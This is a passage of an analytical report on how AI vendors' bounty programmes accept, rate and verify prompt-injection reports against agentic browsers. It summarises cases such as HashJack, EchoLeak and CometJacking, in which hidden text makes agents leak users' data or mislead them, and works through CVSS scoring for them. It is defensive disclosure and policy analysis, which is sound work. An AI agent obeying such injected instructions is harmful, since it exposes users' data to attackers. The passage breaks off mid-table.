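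According to SecurityWeek, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either, and up to $10,000 in Google's lowest tier of products. OODA Loop's figure of $30,000 is higher than any payment SecurityWeek lists. One panel now reviews all the rewards and pays the higher of the amounts allowed by the abuse and security tables, so researchers no longer lose money by misjudging which kind of problem they have found.

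*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the model that plans the agent's actions as inherently vulnerable to indirect injection, because it reads untrusted pages. Google therefore put controls around the model. For each task, a separate function that does not see web content decides which origins are relevant. The agent can read from some of these origins, but it can click, type or send data only on a second group. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, sees a description of each proposed action without the page's content and vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry stolen data. It asks the user to confirm before the agent visits banking or medical sites.

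Google pays up to $20,000 for breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's AI agent. Researchers get nothing for only persuading the planning model to attempt something, because Google expects that to happen. Getting the agent to act on a site outside its permitted set is a breach, because Chrome is supposed to prevent it. Many different injections might exploit the same gap, so reviewers can treat them as one bug and developers can fix it.

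Whether bypassing a control would earn a reward is clearer for some controls than for others. Parker describes the limits on origins as boundaries but calls the critic a layer of defence, and it is uncertain whether fooling the critic alone would qualify. Google's page classifier admittedly misses some attacks. Google's first release tracked only the sites where the agent could act, with no separate list of sites it could only read. The maximum reward is not much of a guide to typical payments, since Zenity received $1,000 for everything it reported to Google.

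### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists prompt injection attacks "that do not have a security impact on users other than the ..." among the issues that usually earn no bounty. This implies that an attack affecting another user can qualify. Microsoft added Copilot Mode in Edge to the covered products on 27 October 2025.

The payout for such a report is harder to predict. Microsoft pays by type of flaw, and its table has no row for prompt injection. An injection that sent out a user's email might count as information disclosure, with a maximum of $12,000, or as "Inference Manipulation", with a maximum of $8,000. The $30,000 maximum applies to code injection and a similar class of software bug. A critical information disclosure flaw earns $12,000 if the report is good and $4,000 if it is poor.

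Two other Microsoft exclusions could matter more than the one that mentions injection. Microsoft may refuse to pay for categories of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". If it is working on injection in general, it could apply this to almost any injection. It also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but in 2025 OpenAI's bounty excluded model issues, which left researchers with the feedback form. Microsoft says a finding outside this programme may still earn money under its standard award policy.

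On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed an unpaid disclosure programme and directed all reports to its paid bounty on HackerOne. The unpaid programme had excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" (Anthropic, 2026), which, read literally, would cover any attempt at prompt injection. The new rules omit that phrase. They limit the bounty to infrastructure and code, and exclude problems with model content and responses, such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations.

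Anthropic's new policy mentions neither prompt injection nor the Claude extension for Chrome. If a page makes the extension forward a user's email, the effect goes beyond the model's response, so a researcher could argue that the missing safeguard is a flaw in the code. Anthropic could answer that the model's response caused the forwarding. The company also reserves the right to treat flaws in a beta product as less important for the first month after release, when a new browser agent may be least tested.

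Anthropic has quickly acknowledged reports of flaws in the extension's code. Koi, a security company, found that the extension accepted commands from any site under Claude's domain, so a malicious page could exploit a weak component on one of those sites and submit a prompt as though the user had written it. Koi reported this on 26 December 2025. Anthropic confirmed it the next day and released a fix on 15 January 2026. LayerX reported another flaw in the extension on 27 April 2026. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic replied within a day that the report duplicated a problem it was already fixing. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and it pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

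Anthropic has a separate, invitation-only programme for jailbreaks. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and are allowed to reveal that they take part, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

### Perplexity's decisions

On whether Perplexity has a bug bounty, its help page *Where do I report security issues?* directs people to the company's Security Center or its vulnerability disclosure programme. The page doesn't list scope or payments. After Brave published its report on Comet in August 2025, Perplexity's head of communications said the company had "a pretty robust bounty program" and had worked with Brave on the fix, according to PPC Land.

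Perplexity and Bugcrowd's handling of individual reports is therefore the clearest public evidence of what the programme accepts. Perplexity paid Hacktron for its scripting flaw, but reviewers at first closed the three injection reports. Zenity then reported that a calendar invite could make Comet send out local files. Bugcrowd raised that report to P1 on 21 November 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability on 4 December, according to the timeline in *PerplexedBrowser*.

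Zenity's attack and CometJacking both made Comet send private data to an outsider, and both relied on the model following an attacker's text. The verdicts may have differed because access to files on a user's computer looks more like a conventional breach than access to email, because reviewers judged injections more carefully after the October reversals, or both. Whatever the reason, a researcher in August could not have known from earlier decisions how Perplexity would treat such a report.

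Some complaints about the programme are weaker than others. A researcher known as rizi85 reported that the agent in Perplexity's web app would misuse its tools, for example by reading a system file inside its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code. By his account, Bugcrowd replied that this was a feature and that only escapes from the sandbox mattered. He pointed out that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes tool misuse in its guide for AI agents. But a risk on such a list is not a vulnerability in every product, and the file belonged to a disposable environment in his own session. OpenAI's bounty also excludes activity that stays inside the sandbox, and tells researchers how to check whether they are still inside it before they report an escape.

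### A study of 264 AI vendors

The companies that make AI browsers are unusual in having detailed rules. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, taken from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched each company's website, bounty platforms and the standard file where websites publish security contacts, and found 168 documents. Ninety-six companies, or 36 per cent, had no channel for reporting flaws, and 40 per cent offered paid bounties.

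Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units and assigned each to a theme. Two of them separately coded the same random sample of 100 units and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement), then one coded the rest. They also traced how the policies had changed, using archived copies up to August 2025.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
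|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation failures | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Policies in the study most often accepted issues described by the security property an attacker breaks, and less often those described by a technique or an undesirable output. This matters for prompt injection because the same attack can be described either way. An injection that reads someone's email is also unauthorised data access, which no policy in the study excluded. OpenAI and Google have since written rules based on an attack's result, an approach the study's figures support.

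The ten-to-four count is weak evidence by itself. It comes from 14 mentions among 264 companies and combines direct and indirect injection, so it does not show how many vendors would have accepted a report of a hijacked browser. Vendors with no stated rule may still fix such flaws. The maker of the code editor Cursor had no rule about AI flaws, yet it patched one that let an injection run code on a user's computer. The study ended before Google's new programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty began.

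Piao and colleagues also recorded why vendors excluded AI flaws of all kinds. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five said researchers could not reproduce the results consistently, and four considered the risk low. Only two, including OpenAI, argued that they could not patch the problem. Most vendors had more ordinary objections than the impossibility of a fix, which dominates public debate about prompt injection. A better report could overcome several of these objections.

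The researchers placed OpenAI and Brave among eight companies that exclude AI problems from their bounties but receive reports of them through another channel. Brave's rules treated "issues with models" as ineligible, although Brave's own researchers had reported the injection in Comet.

### Whether exclusion is reasonable

One argument for excluding injections is that a bounty pays one person for one flaw, so the vendor has to know when two reports describe the same flaw. For a scripting bug, the vendor can compare the faulty code. Two injections with different wording might exploit the same weakness or different ones, and nobody can inspect the model to find out. If every successful wording counted, a vendor could pay indefinitely without making its product safer. OpenAI's point about fixes supports this argument, since retraining a model improves its resistance to many attacks without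 guaranteeing that any one of them will fail.

Reviewing reports is also becoming more work, since AI systems now produce them in large numbers. SecurityWeek reported that in 2026 Google began phasing out some bonuses for conventional Chrome bugs after a surge of AI-driven submissions, although Google expected its total payments to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025. Anthropic may close unproven AI-written reports as Not Applicable. Prompt injections are easy to write but slow to check, because a reviewer may have to run each one many times, so a programme that accepted them all would attract a great many.

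Researchers object that exclusion leaves them without a private way to report a real danger. This is true of the 96 companies in Piao and colleagues' study that had no reporting channel at all, but seldom of the large vendors. OpenAI has a form, Anthropic has an email address for model problems, and Microsoft has a category called "AI derived harm" in its reporting portal. OpenAI also extends its safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for good-faith research, to work on model issues. These channels generally offer no reward or formal verdict. Without a verdict, researchers have nothing to appeal, and those who hear nothing may conclude that publishing is the only way to get an answer.

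It fits the Comet disputes less well, because Cato, LayerX and ActiveFence all reported through a private channel and a reviewer closed their reports. A written rule like The Browser Company's would have given them something definite to argue from, although that company also forbids participants to disclose any report, even a rejected one, without its consent.

Paying for results addresses much of the vendors' case. Reviewers can group injections by the missing safeguard, and vendors have something to fix whenever code could have prevented the harm. OpenAI's change to links and Anthropic's stricter check on which sites can command its extension are such fixes. The grouping needs care, because a vendor that pays once per underlying cause could call the model's susceptibility the cause and pay for only one injection ever. Vendors can also hire testers, as Perplexity did with Trail of Bits before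 Comet's launch. Hired testers can report on a whole class of attacks without competing to be first, but outsiders who find something later still need a place to report it.

Some outside researchers can sell their findings to someone other than the vendor. 0DIN's *Program Scope* describes a bounty programme that covers many companies' models and applications and pays $1,000 to $5,000 for a prompt injection that makes an application disclose data it should not.

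Result-based rules still leave out harm done by words alone, such as the false medicine dose in HashJack. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the publicly reported AI incidents they examined, while 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Their incident data came mostly from news coverage, which favours false or offensive output over less visible data theft, so the true gap may be smaller. They recommend that vendors at least track these problems through a dedicated reporting channel, even if they don't pay for reports.

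## How severity is rated, and why ratings diverge

In the summer of 2025, Cato reported HashJack, its technique of hiding instructions in a link to a genuine site, to three vendors. Google rated it low severity and declined to change anything. Microsoft fixed it. Perplexity's reviewers closed the report as Not Applicable, then rated it critical seven weeks later. The responses differed partly because the browsers differ, and partly because of the rating schemes and the people who apply them.

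### Two scales

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams. To produce a score, an analyst picks a value for each of eight properties of the flaw. Most values carry a numerical weight, and a formula combines the weights into a base score from 0 to 10. These are the choices that matter for prompt injection, as defined in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, with their weights:

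| Property | Choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: the attacker can strike from across the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low: the attacker can expect repeated success | 0.77 |
| | High: success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None: the attacker needs no account on the target | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
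| | Required: someone other than the attacker has to do something | 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged, or changed if the damage reaches something that a different authority protects | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | High, low or no loss | 0.56, 0.22 or 0 |

Analysts write their choices as a string, such as AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:N. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the string too, so others can see how they reached it. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

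Bugcrowd's scale has no formula. Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Priority* defines five levels in words:

| Level | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| P1, critical | An outsider gains administrator rights, runs code remotely, steals money or does something comparable |
| P2, high | The flaw affects the software's security and the processes that depend on it |
| P3, medium | The flaw affects many users and needs little or no action from them |
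| P4, low | The flaw affects single users and needs their action or other significant preconditions |
| P5, informational | Nobody can exploit the flaw, or the behaviour is by design or an acceptable business risk |

P1 and P2 depend on the damage, while P3 and P4 depend on how many people an attack reaches and what they have to do. A prompt injection can fit both descriptions. If a link makes an agent forward someone's email, the attack works on one user at a time and needs a click, which suggests P4. But the stolen email may contain the login code for an administrator's account, which suggests P1. P5 covers behaviour that is by design, so Google's verdict on HashJack would put it there.

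Besides these definitions, reviewers also start from the baseline ratings that Bugcrowd (2016) publishes. According to Bugcrowd's *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing*, the company has since added AI flaws to that list, which it uses alongside a tool for converting ratings to CVSS. A baseline helps once everyone agrees what type of flaw a report describes, but in the disputes over Comet, reviewers and researchers often disagreed about that.

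### One injection, three scores

Suppose a user asks an agentic browser to summarise a page, and hidden text on the page makes the agent read the user's email on another site, send it to the attacker and post messages in the user's name. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives this attack three quite different scores, depending on how the analyst describes it. NIST is the US standards institute, and it also scores published vulnerabilities.

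An analyst who counts the attack as data theft across sites chooses AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:N. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Combined loss:** 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.8064.
2. **Impact, with changed scope:** 7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.758.
3. **Exploitability:** 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835.
4. **Score:** 1.08 × (5.758 + 2.835) = 9.28, which rounds up to 9.3. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place.

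Another analyst accepts all of this but sets attack complexity to high because the agent obeys the hidden text only some of the time. That lowers its weight from 0.77 to 0.44 and exploitability to 1.620, so the score becomes 1.08 × (5.758 + 1.620) = 7.97, which rounds up to 8.0.

A third analyst believes that the report shows only an assistant displaying an attacker's words, and chooses AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N. The combined loss is now 0.22. With unchanged scope, the impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412 and the score is 1.412 + 1.620 = 3.03, which rounds up to 3.1. (The match with the version number is a coincidence.)

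| How the analyst describes the attack | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and actions across sites, works reliably | 5.758 | 2.835 | 9.3 | Critical |
| The same, works unreliably | 5.758 | 1.620 | 8.0 | High |
| Misleading text, works unreliably | 1.412 | 1.620 | 3.1 | Low |

The judgement about what the attacker achieved affects the score most. Reliability accounts for the 1.3-point drop from 9.3 to 8.0. The further drop to 3.1 comes from scope and the losses. If the analyst sets scope to unchanged first, the score falls to 6.8, and the smaller losses account for the remaining 3.7 points. If the analyst reduces the losses first, they account for 4.6 points and scope for 0.3. Whether the user had to act matters less. If the analyst decides that asking for a summary is not an interaction that the attack requires, the 9.3 becomes 10.0.

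Smaller disagreements about the damage also change the score. An injection that only copies data causes no integrity loss, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 7.4. LayerX described CometJacking as copying email and calendar entries, so 7.4 fits it better.

FIRST tells analysts to limit the impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. For a conventional bug, a short proof is usually enough, because a script that can read one page of a site can normally read the others. An agent that repeats a false phone number might not forward email when told to, because it may have separate defences against each. The analyst therefore has to rely on what the report demonstrates. A researcher who reports an injection but shows only a changed summary is likely to get a score close to 3.1, even if the same weakness would allow an attack rated 9.3.

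Attack complexity is arguable too. A language model's randomness is outside the attacker's control, which suggests high complexity. But FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the product's standard defences, so the effort of finding wording that passes the filters should not count. If an attack works nearly every time once someone has found the wording, its complexity is low.

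### EchoLeak's two scores

Microsoft and NIST disagreed in this way about EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The flaw made the assistant leak internal data, such as chat histories and documents, without any action by the user, according to *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* by the security company Field Effect. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and Field Effect reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

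Microsoft assigned EchoLeak an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, and published it on 11 June 2025. It did so although customers had nothing to install, and although the flaw consisted of what it called "Ai command injection". The record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, has both scores:

| Scorer | Scope | Confidentiality loss | Integrity loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Changed | High | Low | 9.3, Critical |
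| NIST | Unchanged | High | None | 7.5, High |

They agreed that the attack was easy to repeat, needed no action from a user, and caused a serious loss of confidential data. They differed on scope and on whether the attack also caused some loss of integrity. Changing NIST's scope rating alone would raise its score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding a low integrity loss would bring it to 9.3.

NIST gave EchoLeak the same CVSS string that Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* uses as its example for an ordinary software flaw from 2023, so NIST in effect scored it as a normal data leak. Microsoft's choice of changed scope implies that the assistant and the documents it leaked were under different security authorities. The record gives no reasons for either choice, and both are defensible when one company runs the assistant and the document store. The case for changed scope is stronger in an agentic browser,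 because the assistant belongs to the browser's maker and the stolen email may sit on another company's servers behind that company's login.

The vendor gave EchoLeak the higher score, which shows that scores can diverge even when a vendor isn't underrating its own flaw. Researchers often suspect vendors of doing this, since vendors usually score flaws in their own products. Both scorers published their strings, so anyone can find the two choices that account for the difference. Outsiders can't trace a disagreement this way when a rating is published only as "low" or "P1".

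### HashJack at three vendors

Neither Google nor Perplexity published a CVSS string for HashJack, but Cato recorded each vendor's response and each product's behavior. The dates and test results below come from Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*.

| | Google (Gemini in Chrome) | Microsoft (Copilot in Edge) | Perplexity (Comet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cato's report | 23 August to the Chrome programme; 1 October to the abuse programme | 20 August | 30 July to Perplexity; 14 August through Bugcrowd |
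| First verdict | Reproduced on 25 August, but not treated as a vulnerability | Confirmed on 12 September | Not Applicable on 19 August |
| Rating | Low | None in Cato's account | P1 on 10 October |
| Position on 25 November | Won't Fix (Intended Behavior) since 3 October | Fix reported on 27 October | Final fix on 18 November |
| False text in answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker's links | Often rewritten as Google searches | Confirmation needed before opening | Shown as direct links |
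| Sends user data by itself | No | No | Yes |

Google's Chrome team gave a low severity rating, S3, only to a narrow side issue: Chrome normally turns a link in the assistant's answer into a Google search, but sometimes failed to do so. The team explicitly did not treat HashJack itself as a vulnerability. Google's abuse team then gave the separate report a lower severity, S4, and a priority of P3. Google's priorities show how soon someone should work on an issue, so this P3 is unrelated to Bugcrowd's.

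Simonovich tested six scenarios. In five, the assistant only had to write something, such as a fake support number or a link to a fake login page, and all three products did. In the sixth, it had to fetch an address belonging to the attacker with the user's account details attached, and only Comet did that.

This difference largely explains why Perplexity's final rating is so much higher than Google's. On Chrome, the demonstrated harm is misleading text, which scores 4.3 if the attack works reliably and 3.1 if it doesn't. On Comet, it is theft of account data, which scores 7.4, or 8.2 if the analyst also counts the false text as a small loss of integrity. The gap would exist even if one careful person had rated both products.

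P1 is still a level higher than those CVSS figures suggest. An analyst would score it 9.3 only if they believed the injection could also make serious changes in the user's accounts, which Cato's six scenarios did not test. However, Bugcrowd's definition of P1 includes theft of money, and a reviewer could reasonably see stolen account details as a step towards that.

Google and Microsoft disagreed more over policy than over differences between their products. Edge and Chrome behaved almost identically, and Edge arguably had the better protection because it asked the user to confirm before it opened a link. Yet Microsoft fixed HashJack and Google did not. Microsoft told Cato that it treats each new variant of indirect prompt injection as a separate case that deserves investigation, and that it had also looked for similar variants. Google does not consider influence over an assistant's words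 a security problem, so it sees no need to fix another variant.

Perplexity's verdict may have gone from Not Applicable to critical because Cato's evidence changed. The browser was Comet throughout, so a difference between products can't explain the change. Bugcrowd first closed the case because it could not identify a security impact. Two days later Simonovich supplied additional scenarios, and Bugcrowd reopened the case and marked it reproducible. His timeline doesn't show which scenarios the original report contained. If that report showed only false text, Bugcrowd's first verdict matched Google's, the later rating reflected the data theft, and the reversal was reasonable.

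It would not explain the delay. Bugcrowd had a reproducible report from 21 August, and the timeline shows no activity for the next 50 days. On 10 October Perplexity acknowledged that it had mishandled the report, and the case was rated P1 (critical) the same day. The information behind that rating had probably been in the queue for seven weeks.

Simonovich himself thinks widespread exploitation is unlikely. He told Help Net Security that the risk is lower because the victim must open the link and then ask the assistant a question. CVSS can't express this well. FIRST counts user actions under user interaction, which has only two values, so opening a link and then asking a question scores the same as a single click.

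HashJack failed on Atlas and on Claude for Chrome. Simonovich told Help Net Security that Claude's extension has no direct access to the part of the web address after the # sign. That design choice removed the attacker's route to the model, so there was nothing to rate for that product.

### ActiveFence's phishing notice

Perplexity also changed its mind about a much milder attack, the fake upgrade notice that ActiveFence got Comet to display. Comet sent nothing to the attacker, and the victim still had to follow the link and type in a card number.

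Perplexity marked the report "non-applicable" on 25 September 2025, nine days after ActiveFence submitted it. ActiveFence published its post on 6 October, and on 9 October Perplexity reclassified the finding as "Markdown/HTML Injection" and raised its severity, though ActiveFence doesn't say to what level. ActiveFence then took the post down for four days while Perplexity worked on the flaw.

How a reviewer categorizes the attack affects its score even when the facts stay the same. As misleading text, the attack scores 3.1 or 4.3. Analysts commonly give 6.1 (AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:L/I:L/A:N) to a flaw that lets a crafted link insert an attacker's script into a trusted page. A reviewer who sees a false notice inside Comet as that kind of problem, rather than as a chatbot error, will give it a similar score.

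The original verdict had some basis. Under many vendors' rules, a link that the victim has to click would not count as a security flaw. ActiveFence also called the assistant's actions "normal AI behavior", explaining that an assistant should display formatted text and summarise everything on a page. It objected that Comet put users at risk in doing so.

The attack may also have been hard to reproduce. ActiveFence's early attempts failed. Later ones worked after the testers had used up their free requests, and the attack kept working after the warnings about the limit stopped. The testers suspected that Comet had switched them to a smaller model, but they could not see inside the product to check. In some tests the same hidden text produced different results in later conversations, and Comet once refused to summarise a document until the tester added "please" to the request. The testers then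 reworked the text until it succeeded consistently.

A reviewer with a paid account and a fresh session might have seen a different result than the report describes. ActiveFence does not say whether that happened or give Perplexity's reasons for either verdict.

### OpenAI's 50 per cent rule

An injection's attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it makes the agent do what the attacker wants. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, sets a minimum rate for reports that third-party text hijacked a victim's agent: the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time.

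The rule makes practical sense. Suppose an injection works 5 per cent of the time. A reviewer who tries it ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing only failures (0.95¹⁰ = 0.599), and needs 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. Each attempt requires a fresh session in which the agent works through the page again. If a programme accepted such reports, its reviewers would spend most of their time on attacks they could not tell apart from mistakes or inventions.

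The rule also helps researchers. Vendors often reject AI reports because they cannot reproduce them, and researchers know from a published figure how reliable an attack has to be. This gives them a reason to keep improving an attack before reporting it. ActiveFence's hidden text failed at first and later succeeded consistently, so an injection with a low success rate may just be unfinished.

The main objection concerns exposure, the number of people an attack reaches. An attacker who puts text on a public page doesn't need it to work on any particular person. If 1,000 visitors ask their agents to read the page and the injection works 5 per cent of the time, the attacker can expect about 50 victims:

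1,000 × 0.05 = 50

An injection that works 5 per cent of the time and reaches 1,000 visitors produces 50 victims on average, the same as one that works half the time and reaches 100. OpenAI's rule accepts only the second. If each attempt is independent, the first will usually produce between 36 and 64 victims, and 59 visitors are enough for a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

The 1,000 are people whose agents read the page, who may be a small share of everyone who opens it. Failed attempts can also draw attention to the attack. When Comet detected ActiveFence's instructions, it refused to summarise the page, and 950 refusals would probably lead someone to complain. For an attack on one chosen person, a 5 per cent success rate is much less dangerous than 50 per cent. The objection is strongest for text on a popular site, where the attacker can wait for visitors and leaves few traces.

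Another objection is that the minimum rate is the same whatever the damage. An injection that empties a bank account one time in ten is worse than one that reveals a user's bookmarks nine times in ten, but only the second meets the 50 per cent requirement. Under CVSS, an unreliable attack loses a little over a point instead of being discarded, and can still score 8.0. FIRST's examples of high complexity include a race condition, a timing error that, like an unreliable injection, an attacker may have to try repeatedly to exploit.

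The comparison isn't perfect, since an attacker can often retry a race condition against the same machine, while an injection may get one chance with each visitor. But an injection on a public page can be tried on many visitors.

Two reviewers who both follow the rule could also reach different verdicts on a report close to the 50 per cent threshold. OpenAI's announcement did not specify how many attempts a reviewer makes or which user requests count. If a reviewer tries an injection ten times and requires five successes, an injection with a true success rate of 40 per cent will pass 37 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent will fail 17 per cent of the time. A model update between the report and the review could also change the verdict.

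Vendors could answer much of the criticism by lowering the required success rate as the damage grows. A vendor might require 50 per cent when an injection leaks something minor and accept 5 per cent when it moves money. Reviewers would then need dozens of runs to check the most serious reports, but relatively few reports would need that much work. OpenAI already has some room to do this because it can pay for flaws outside its listed categories.

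FIRST leaves the number of customers, the money lost and the danger to life out of CVSS scores, and advises organisations to consider them separately. An injection rated 8.0 could therefore reach five people or five million. The CVSS *User Guide* warns against treating a base score as a measure of risk, and recommends a fuller assessment that includes exposure and threat.

### Schemes for AI flaws

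Microsoft and OWASP have both written schemes that deal with prompt injection directly. Microsoft uses its classification to guide triage, and it rates an injection by the result:

| What the injection allows | Severity |
|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data or taking privileged actions for them, with no action by the user | Critical |
| The same, after one or more clicks by the user | Important, the next level down |

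Microsoft lists influence over the generated output separately from theft and unauthorised actions. It also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit but sets no minimum success rate, so an unreliable injection can still qualify.

Microsoft's classification removes the largest source of variation in the CVSS example, because the reviewer has to identify a specific harm before choosing a level. It also lowers the rating more than CVSS does when the user has to click. The attack that scored 9.3 is Critical in CVSS even though the user has to act, but Microsoft would rate it Important. EchoLeak is Critical under both. HashJack in Edge, where the assistant displayed false text and asked before it opened links, would fall under influence over the output. Microsoft still fixed it, so it does not only fix injections that steal data.

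Microsoft lists harmful content issues separately and marks each as in or out of scope for investigation, with no severity level. The list includes false or misleading information created with intent to deceive, which could plausibly cover HashJack's false medicine dose. A reviewer could then look at the false dose without calling it a security vulnerability, but without a severity level, it is unclear how urgently anyone would act.

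OWASP's proposed AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do, on the theory that an agent's abilities multiply the harm from a flaw. Version 0.8 requires a CVSS 4.0 score, so the scores worked out above are not valid inputs. CVSS 4.0 replaces the scope property with separate entries for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems, which would have required Microsoft and NIST to state where they thought EchoLeak's damage fell.

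The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. They include how far it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps memories between sessions, and how much its behaviour varies for the same input. The formula is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat) × mitigation

The threat value is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if neither is known. OWASP scores demonstrations almost as high as real attacks because an injection is usually written in ordinary language that anyone can copy. The mitigation value ranges from 1.00 for weak or missing protection to 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

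One of OWASP's examples is a prompt injection that gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS 4.0 score is 2.1, and the ten factors add up to 6.5. The increase is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.08, rounded to 7.1, and the rating from Low to High. In such cases, OWASP recommends that the vendor restrict the agent, by limiting its tools or requiring more human approval, rather than concentrate on patching the flaw.

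Unpredictable behaviour raises the AIVSS score. The assistant in the example gets a full point for it, and without that point the result would be 6.3, which is Medium. Unpredictability lowers a CVSS score, because an attack that works only sometimes has high complexity, and OWASP's own CVSS assessment of the example made that deduction. Under OpenAI's rule, enough unpredictability disqualifies a report. Each approach has a rationale, since unreliability makes an agent harder to defend, an attack harder to carry out, and a demonstration harder to review. A vendor that quotes a severity rating for an injection needs to explain which of these effects it considered.

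AIVSS includes a factor for acting without approval, which would give Comet and Edge different scores in the HashJack case. Comet fetched the attacker's address without asking, while Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link. However, CVSS already reflects much of that difference in its score for the damage, so AIVSS risks counting it twice.

The more serious weakness is that most of the ten factors describe the product rather than the individual flaw. The same abilities are likely to raise the score of every flaw in an agent, and the scores bunch together. In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are Critical. After the adjustment, they range from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are Critical. These scores would give a vendor with limited staff little help in deciding what to fix first.

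The mitigation value can lower a score just as strongly. Strong protections multiply the score by 0.67, which reduces even a 10 to 6.7, so a vendor that rates its own protections as strong can bring any flaw down to Medium or lower. OWASP tries to prevent this by assuming weak protection unless the assessor can demonstrate otherwise, and it describes the 0.67 as provisional until organisations report data from real deployments. It also warns against reading much into decimals or averaging the scores.

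OWASP is working on a companion method that would replace the numeric score with a series of decisions, using the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization framework. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has already applied that framework to EchoLeak. Its entry in the GCVE record lists no known exploitation, an automatable attack, and total technical impact. Whether an attacker can automate an injection comes closer to measuring exposure than anything in the CVSS base score, but CISA's entry has no field for how often the attack works.

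## When a fix counts as complete

After a vendor accepts and rates a report, it changes the product and someone retries the attack. For a scripting bug, one retest is usually enough to confirm the fix. Hacktron confirmed Perplexity's patch for its Comet bug the day after the release. Prompt injection fixes are harder to confirm, because the same text can fail on one attempt and work on the next, and new wording can work after the original has stopped working.

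### Brave's first report on Comet

Brave reported its Reddit attack on Comet to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Two days later, Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix. Brave tested again on 28 July, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August, Brave gave notice that it would publish. It ran a final test on 13 August, concluded that the flaw "appears to be patched", and published on 20 August.

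Brave kept testing. In an update to their post, Chaikin and Sahib wrote that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here" and that they had reported it again. The update is undated, but Willison mentioned it on 25 August, so it came within five days of publication.

Perplexity's head of communications, Jesse Dwyer, said "This vulnerability is fixed", according to SQ Magazine, which adds that the company also told CNET it had patched the flaw. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* reported without qualification that Perplexity had fixed the issue. SQ Magazine dates Brave's first report to 11 August, but Brave's timeline shows that it gave notice of public disclosure that day and that Perplexity had known of the flaw since July.

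Dwyer and Brave could both have been right, because Dwyer was talking about one vulnerability and Brave's update was about a kind of attack. Brave's own test of 13 August supported Dwyer. Willison read the update more strongly, writing that someone had defeated the fixes and that the vulnerability remained. Brave did not publish how many attempts it made either time, or whether the later tests used new wording, so outsiders can't tell whether the original text had started working again or a variant had got through.

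The same ambiguity returned in October, when Brave showed that instructions hidden in a screenshot could also steer Comet. PPC Land treated this as a sign of a deeper problem in the browser's design, but Perplexity could call it a new bug. Willison noted that Brave's post left it unclear whether anyone had mitigated the flaws it described.

### Three things "fixed" can mean

| What "fixed" means | How a vendor gets there | What the vendor can promise |
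|---|---|---|
| The reported text no longer works | It blocks the text with a filter or trains the model to ignore it | At most, that this exact text fails |
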